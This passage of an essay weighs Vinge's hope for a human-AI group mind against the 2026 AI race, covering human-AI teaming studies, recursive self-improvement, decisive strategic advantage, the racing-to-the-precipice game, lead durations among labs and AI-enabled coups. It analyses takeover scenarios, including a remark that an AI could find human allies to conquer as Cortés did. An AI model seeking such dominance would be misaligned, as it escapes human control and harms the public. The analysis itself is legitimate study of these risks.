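The players moved on to designing new proteins, arguably a more creative task. Scientists made 146 of the players' designs in the laboratory, and 56 folded into stable proteins, as Brian Koepnick and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2019. But in 2023 David Baker, whose laboratory had helped to create Foldit, released RFdiffusion, an AI system that also designs proteins. A year later he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind.

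The same thing happened in chess. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mixture of humans and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. They were good at deciding which program to consult and which lines to explore. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human has little to add. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all games now end in draws, which makes it hard to tell whether the humans contribute anything.

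Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the general idea in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). They collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. From these they took 370 effect sizes. On average, the combinations beat humans alone by 0.64 standard deviations but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

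Combining humans and AI gained 0.46 over the humans alone when the humans were the stronger partner, but lost 0.54 against the AI alone when the AI was stronger. The loss was probably because people overruled the AI at the wrong times. If this pattern holds, a human partner will do harm on more tasks as AI improves. Tasks that involved creating something showed an average gain of 0.19, but this was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks. Most of the experiments paired one person with one tool, so they are weak evidence about large crowds.

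In a newer experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble work on real product problems, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI did 0.24 standard deviations better, individuals with AI did 0.37 better, and pairs with AI did 0.39 better. So once a person had AI, adding a human colleague raised the average by only 0.02, although pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best solutions. This counts against Vinge's forecast in a way that the chess results do not, because his group mind needs people to gain from being connected to each other, and here AI provided most of the benefit that a colleague would have.

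The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from one person and one model. It looks more like intelligence amplification than a group mind, except that the person did not end up understanding the result.

One reading of modern AI is more favorable to Vinge. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued against thinking of large models mainly as intelligent agents. They compared the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what many others have learned. Companies train language models on an enormous amount of text that people wrote, much of it online. AlphaFold likewise learned from protein structures that scientists had measured and shared over about fifty years. On this view, humanity plus the Internet did come first, in the form of what we call AI.

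This explains well where the models' knowledge came from, but Vinge wanted people who were comfortable enough to take part and who would keep contributing while the group worked. Most people who wrote the training text did so years earlier, for other reasons, and had no idea it would be used this way. They cannot guide what comes next or withdraw when they dislike what a model does, and a company decides what the model is for.

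## Does the AI race of 2026 favour the first mover?

Vinge asked which kind of mind would come first, whereas people now mostly ask which company or state will be first to build very powerful AI. At the same Summit, Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, used "first movers" to mean the first people to have their brains copied into computers. He thought they might gain by filling many niches and building up experience before others arrived.

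The newer question still matters for Vinge's hope. Even if machine AI comes first, a broad public might guide it, as long as no company or government gets so far ahead that it can ignore everyone else.

### How could a lead grow?

A company with the best AI can use it for AI research. If this makes its research faster than its rivals', its next model will be further ahead and will speed up the research again. This loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, and whether it accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express this as a number, r, which is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort behind it doubles. If AI does all the research and the supply of computers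 stays fixed, an r of 1.2 means that each doubling of efficiency takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. With an r of 0.8, each doubling takes about 19 percent longer, so the loop slows down.

Faster progress also makes a given head start more valuable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One measure is the length of task a model can finish, based on how long a person would need. Open-weight models are about 4.4 months behind on this measure, and closed models double their task length every 5.5 months, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same 4.4-month lag would mean closed models could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

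The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination", in Katja Grace's summary (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014). Leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If the transition to superintelligence takes decades, a follower has time to catch up, but if it takes weeks, even a close follower may be far behind when the leader gets there. In a 2019 AI Impacts post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo extended the worry to slower transitions and disputed the common view that trade, theft and coalitions would keep the front-runner in check.

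### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson had argued about this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at MIRI, on a blog in 2008. Their exchange appears in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that improves its own tools in private, uses the better tools to improve them again, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers in roughly this way. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without dominating any industry. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and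 users.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A computer mouse helps an engineer without changing the engineer's brain, whereas an AI that improves AI is improving the researcher. He thought recursivity was a large part of why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's project had not.

Much of the dispute is about how AI improves. Hanson expected wider gaps between competitors where quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and narrower ones where competitors can copy each other or need each other's products. He noted that our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, while farming and industry left much smaller differences between competitors. He attributed these smaller differences mainly to information leaking more easily. AI companies hire each other's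 staff, read the same published research and buy chips from some of the same suppliers, all of which supports Hanson's case for narrower gaps. But a company can stop publishing, and one with much more computing power can try many more ideas.

In a contribution to Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. The largest AI companies now have much bigger budgets, and by the same estimate one that spends 100 billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump.

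Domination may not require outproducing everyone. One reader cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that the two men had help from disease and from large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could find human allies too.

More recent writers have asked the same question about countries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?* (Forethought, 2025) describes how, if AI makes growth itself accelerate, a country that starts ahead could end up with nearly all the world's output without war, just by growing.

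Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took the other side in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that rival states would intervene. A state that feared losing everything could sabotage the leader's project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. The threat of this should deter anyone from trying to win outright. Deterrence works only if rivals notice in time, and a software breakthrough is much harder to see from outside than a missile silo. It also requires governments to stay calm while they threaten each other's data centres.

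### Does racing make the winner less careful?

Developers may skip precautions to gain a lead, so a lead can be dangerous long before it is decisive. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a game between n teams. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

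Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If all teams choose the same safety level s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. If µ and e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

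If every team knows every team's capability, the best team always wins, but it has to be reckless enough to discourage the runner-up from overtaking. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At e = 1, a leader 0.1 ahead runs a 90 percent risk of disaster, and one 0.5 ahead runs a 50 percent risk. The table gives the overall chance of disaster at µ = 1, averaged over all possible leads.

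| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

These results are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for the real industry. Armstrong and colleagues' game also ends after a single success or disaster, while real developers release many models and can learn from smaller failures. The effect of information is still relevant, because AI companies can now see roughly where their rivals stand from public rankings. A narrow lead makes it harder to dominate the world, but it also gives the leader less room to be careful, so close competition may not protect the public.

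### How long do leads last?

A lead among the top AI companies does not last very long. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab, according to DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), a Chinese article about the lab's sudden recovery. By late October the independent tester Artificial Analysis was calling one of Google's Gemini 4 models "the new #1". In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the tester's Intelligence Index, and an OpenAI model took second place. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had earlier both taken first place at launch, the second by four points, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

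But only a few companies trade places like this. The standard version of Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44 in November, 21 points behind Claude, even though Meta has plenty of money.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag will grow by a day each day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

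Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, found a longer lag in hacking and other cyber skills. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on questions like those in a public test, so open-weight models may look closer to the leading models than they are. Raschka noted that the leading developers may also have stronger models they have not released.

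Followers reach any given level within months, but by then the leaders have usually advanced further. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up". This lead is worth a lot of money because many customers pay for the best model available. It would give a country power over others only if being the only one with some ability for a few months were valuable. Hacking is a plausible candidate, and open-weight models are further behind in it than average.

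### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI is accelerating its own development, today's short leads may be a poor guide to future ones. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some components, but humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

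On 29 November, though, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements could be true, despite the apparent contradiction. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research alone. And if each advance takes more work than the last, AI may be essential for keeping progress steady without making it any faster. Things may also have changed between the two statements.

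Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a stronger claim in September. He wrote that progress had clearly accelerated since the summer, and that AI's growing role in AI research was an important reason, according to cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026). He wanted the leading companies to slow down. Critics suspected that the companies really wanted rules that smaller rivals and open-source projects could not afford to follow. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

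Even if AI does speed up AI research, the leader would not necessarily benefit more than its rivals, which also use AI in their research and can often pay to use the leader's models. Grace thought that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power. An AI company might decide differently if its best model were already doing most of its research. It could then keep that model for its own staff, and public rankings would no longer show how far ahead it was.

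### Who can overrule the leader?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order on early government access to new models disclaims any licensing requirement.

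Christiano had expected something like this. In the discussion of Grace's post, he wrote that an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions. Anthropic kept its assets, but its strong position did not protect it and may have attracted the order.

This makes it harder for a company to rule the world, but it is only partly reassuring for everyone else. Withdrawing a model from customers does not delete it, and a government with the power to stop a release could also keep the model for its own use, in which case the first mover might be a state. A long withdrawal would also be open to the objection Vinge made to bans in 1993, that somebody else would get there first.

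The US government has less power over open-weight models. It can forbid American companies to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### What does this mean for Vinge's public?

The evidence supports Vinge in one respect. No developer has got far enough ahead to dictate events, and ordinary people get useful AI soon after the leaders do. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa can point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal. These people have AI that serves their own purposes, and nobody can take it away by changing subscription terms.

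But they have little say over what the most powerful models will be able to do. Companies train those models, including most of the strongest open-weight ones. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so even people who can run and modify a model may not know what data it was trained on.

A public could still guide events through its government, but only if it knew what the government was doing. In early November the US administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

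Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI can do their jobs, whoever controls the AI can manage without them. Vinge put his trust in large numbers of people, but they have much less power if nobody needs their cooperation.

Spreading AI more widely would make such a coup harder, because no small group would have the best systems to itself. But it would also arm the people Vinge called Breakers. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, everyone else has roughly that long to repair the software a new closed model can break into. After that, the Breakers will be able to run equally capable models on their own computers, and the public will have no way to withdraw them.
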